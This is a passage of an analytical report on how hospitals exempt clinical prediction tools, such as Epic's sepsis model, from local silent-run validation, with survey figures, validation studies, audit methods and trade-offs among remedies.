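| Bias, for some or a few models | 29% | 17% |
| Performance after go-live, for all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Performance after go-live, for some or a few models | Not asked | 20% |

This is mildly encouraging. If exemptions were spreading everywhere, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models would probably have fallen, but it rose by eight points for accuracy and 13 for bias. However, the survey counts hospitals, not tools, so a hospital that tested 51 of 100 models is grouped with one that tested all 100. If every hospital had the same number of models, the 2024 answers would be consistent with any share of tested models from about 36% to 76%, even assuming the 15% of hospitals that answered "don't know" had tested none. Only about half of hospitals responded, and the survey would count a test on old records the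 same as a silent run.

News reports often give lower figures. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested their accuracy on local data and 44% tested them for bias. Those numbers come from a *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used the 2023 survey. They nearly match the 63% and 44% in the table, so the study probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The share of hospitals that tested at least some models for accuracy rose from 80% in 2023 to 82% in 2024. Comparing the 61% with the 82% would overstate that rise as 21 points.

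In the *Health Affairs* study, hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to larger groups. A hospital with low margins may therefore leave tools untested without ever granting a formal exemption.

A more recent survey by KLAS Research and UPMC, a large Pennsylvania hospital group, covered just over two dozen leaders. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of health systems evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. Their methods range from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks, and only 44% have a dedicated platform or environment for testing. Because the sample was so small, the 44% has a margin of error of almost 20 points. UPMC also promotes its own testing platform in the survey announcement.

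### Indirect evidence

The remaining evidence, which doesn't measure exemptions, comes from tools that hospitals adopted before independent researchers had tested them, and from other areas where people got used to skipping a safeguard.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, note that in earlier research on admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual threshold, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

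Part of the gap between these results and Epic's own comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. To run the model silently, each hospital would have had to choose a definition and look at its own results. Some of the organizations still using the original model may have tested it and found it works for their patients, but nobody has published a count.

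Epic's AUROC for version 2, however, was roughly right. Epic's internal tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems later measured 0.82 to 0.92. A hospital that trusted Epic's figure would still have needed local data to set the threshold and to find out how many patients the model can't help. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, a point at which Epic advises against relying on the score.

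Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which RWJBarnabas later built its alerts on, to judge which patients with the virus might get worse. Epic had developed the index before the disease existed. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 392 hospital stays at Michigan from the spring of 2020. The AUROC was 0.79. Of the patients whose score reached 68.8, 74% needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died, but only 39% of all patients with one of these outcomes had reached that score.

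So the score was moderately useful, and hospitals that relied on it weren't reckless, but in March 2020 they couldn't have known how well it worked. A hospital that took a score below 68.8 as reassurance would have been wrong about most of the patients who deteriorated. The Michigan data came from about ten weeks of admissions, so a hospital with as many cases could have found this out in a short silent run.

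American law exempts simple laboratory tests from most quality requirements, and this exemption has grown. Howerton and colleagues (2005) report in *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites* that the number of exempt, or waived, test types rose from eight in 1992 to about 40 some 12 years later, while the share of laboratories with only a waiver certificate rose from about a fifth to more than half. Inspectors found that some of these sites didn't have the current instructions or skipped the manufacturer's quality checks. The growth may have been reasonable, because manufacturers had made many tests simpler and patients got results faster. But it shows that an exemption for a few cases can come to cover most of a field while the rule stays in force.

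Sociologist Diane Vaughan called the psychological side of this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals on its booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, although it had never been part of the design. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) applies the idea to hospitals, where staff may skip a step because they think the rule is inefficient or believe that skipping it helps the patient.

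Nurses using barcode medication systems are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. In *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, including unreadable barcodes and dead scanner batteries. Many of the nurses were responding sensibly to equipment that didn't work, so telling them to follow the rule would not have solved the problem.

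A nurse who skips a barcode scan and a committee that exempts an alert from its silent run can both treat the absence of a known accident as evidence of safety. The comparison is imperfect because the committee, unlike the nurse, is following the rules. The barcode study also suggests that a hospital with many exemptions should check whether its silent runs are needlessly slow before blaming the people who avoid them.

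### Auditing the exemptions

An audit starts with a list of all live tools. The committee's own register is not enough because it omits tools that never reached the committee. The auditor can also search the record system for active alerts and scoring jobs, read purchasing contracts, and ask each department what its staff use.

Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many tools are on neither. Suppose the register contains 40 tools and a separate search finds 35, including 28 of the registered ones. The search found 70% of the registered tools. If it also found 70% of all tools, the total is 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50. The two lists contain 47 different tools, so about three are on neither. This is probably an underestimate, because a model hidden inside a larger product is likely to be missing from both lists.

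For each tool, the auditor records:

- the version now running, and where
- the version that completed a silent run, and when
- the reason for any exemption, who approved it and when it expires
- the tool's risk level, monthly alerts and number of patients checked

If nobody can find out who approved the exemption or why, the auditor should record the tool as untested, not as exempt. The hospital may need the vendor's help to identify versions, and Black Book recommends writing audit rights into every contract. For Epic's tools, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects outside studies that are a useful starting point but can't replace a local check.

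The auditor then calculates coverage overall, by alerts and by risk. The table shows why risk matters, using two invented hospitals that each have 50 tools and overall coverage of 60%.

| Risk level | Live tools at each hospital | Tested at hospital A | Tested at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) |
| Medium | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| Low | 20 | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
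| All | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |

Hospital B has mostly tested the tools that were easy to test. Someone other than the tool's owner should assign the risk levels. Otherwise, hospital B could improve its figures by relabelling its high-risk tools as lower risk.

The most informative step is to run a random sample of exempt tools silently, which is easiest before go-live. Each time the committee grants an exemption, it can hold a random draw that gives the tool a one-in-five chance of being run silently anyway. The draw should include devices with regulatory clearance, since they also need a local check.

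Exempt tools that are already live are harder to test. The hospital can hide the alerts on a few units for a limited time if staff there have another safe way to catch the same problem. Otherwise, it can leave the alerts on and compare the stored outputs with patients' charts and an independent count of eligible cases. This comparison will reveal broken data feeds and patients missing from the outputs, but the accuracy figures will be less reliable because the alerts have already influenced care.

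A small sample can miss all the faulty tools. If 4 of 20 exempt tools are faulty, a random sample of five has a 28% chance of including none of them, and a sample of ten has a 4% chance. The hospital might test every exempt tool that produces many alerts and a random sample of the rest. If a sampled tool fails, the committee should check every other tool that used the same exemption route, because the fault may lie in the reason for the exemption.

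### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it limits | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Temporary waivers that become permanent | Regular reviews, which can turn into automatic renewals |
| A cap on exemptions | The total number of untested tools | Pressure to relabel tools or combine them |
| Independent approval | Exemptions that suit the project team | Delay, and a shortage of qualified people |
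| Shorter silent runs | Exemptions granted to save time | Too few events to measure accuracy |
| Testing after go-live | Tools that remain untested for years | Patients are exposed, and the alerts affect the results |

An expiry date works only if something happens when it passes. Switching off an alert that nurses depend on would be dangerous, so a committee will probably renew the exemption instead. A better default is for expiry to trigger a short check of the data feed and a review of whether anyone still needs the tool. UW Health once used a model to predict busy days in an emergency department so that it could call in an extra physician. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and retired the model because it was no longer needed. Retiring unneeded exempt tools also raises coverage. If the hospital with 50 tools dropped five exempt ones, coverage would rise from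 60% to 67% without any new tests.

If a cap allows at most ten exempt tools, the committee must test or retire one of them before exempting another. But teams can get around a cap on the number of tools by registering five alerts as one product. A cap on the share of alerts that come from exempt tools is harder to evade, and it focuses review on the tools whose alerts clinicians see most. Either cap needs an emergency exception with its own expiry date.

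Independent approval means that the person who grants an exemption is not responsible for the project's budget or launch date. Adding more approvers doesn't make approval independent. Chang and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals had more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive models, and a quarter had four. With four bodies, each may assume that another has done the checking. Small hospitals may not have anyone independent who understands the tools, but several could share a reviewer.

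Shorter silent runs are probably the best value for most exempt tools. Two-week runs for all 20 exempt tools would take 40 weeks in total, less than two six-month runs. Engineers still have to connect each tool and someone has to read the charts, so the savings in staff time are smaller. Because a two-week run mainly checks the data feed, the hospital should report full and short runs separately. If it counted both as "tested", it could raise coverage from 60% to 100% in a few months while learning very little about the exempt tools' accuracy.

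Many older tools can only be tested after go-live, and a stepped-wedge trial can make this kind of testing quite strong for new ones. But if it replaced silent runs in general, patients would be exposed to faults while the hospital looked for them. It would also depend on hospitals testing later as promised, and the national survey suggests that many don't, since only 58% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models after go-live.

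A hospital with limited resources could address most of the problem by setting expiry dates and doing a two-week run for each exempt tool. The random sample should come next, because without it the hospital can't tell whether its exemptions are safe.

### When exemptions make patients safer

High coverage is not always the best use of a hospital's effort. In a science advisory in *Circulation*, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) call for evaluation in proportion to risk. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has 10 high-risk tools and 40 low-risk ones, and has time for ten silent runs. Suppose also that one tool in five has a serious fault, and that a fault in a high-risk tool does 100 times as much harm as one in a low-risk tool.

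If the hospital picks ten tools at random, it will test two high-risk and eight low-risk tools on average. The expected harm it prevents is 2 × 0.2 × 100 + 8 × 0.2 × 1, or about 42 units. If it exempts all the low-risk tools and tests the ten high-risk ones, it prevents 10 × 0.2 × 100, or 200 units. Coverage is 20% either way, but testing the high-risk tools prevents almost five times as much expected harm.

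Hospitals may already set priorities in this way. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to do local testing than those using them for some other purposes, such as planning outpatient follow-up. However, the survey asked about hospitals' models in general, so it doesn't show whether the inpatient models were the ones they tested.

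The argument depends on two assumptions that a hospital can check. The first is that the committee can recognize a low-risk tool. If its risk ratings were no better than chance, the selective hospital would do no better than the random one. A hospital can test this assumption with the random sample of exempt tools, where a low rate of serious faults would be good evidence that the committee is choosing well. The hospital should weight faults by severity, because ten misspelled reminders matter less than one wrong dose.

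The other assumption is that the time saved goes into testing riskier tools. A hospital can check this by recording how many staff hours each exemption saves and how many it spends on silent runs of high-risk tools. If exemptions rise from 5 to 20 and the high-risk tools get longer runs, more chart reviews or faster repairs, the policy is working as intended. If the hours spent on those tools stay the same, the hospital is only doing less testing.
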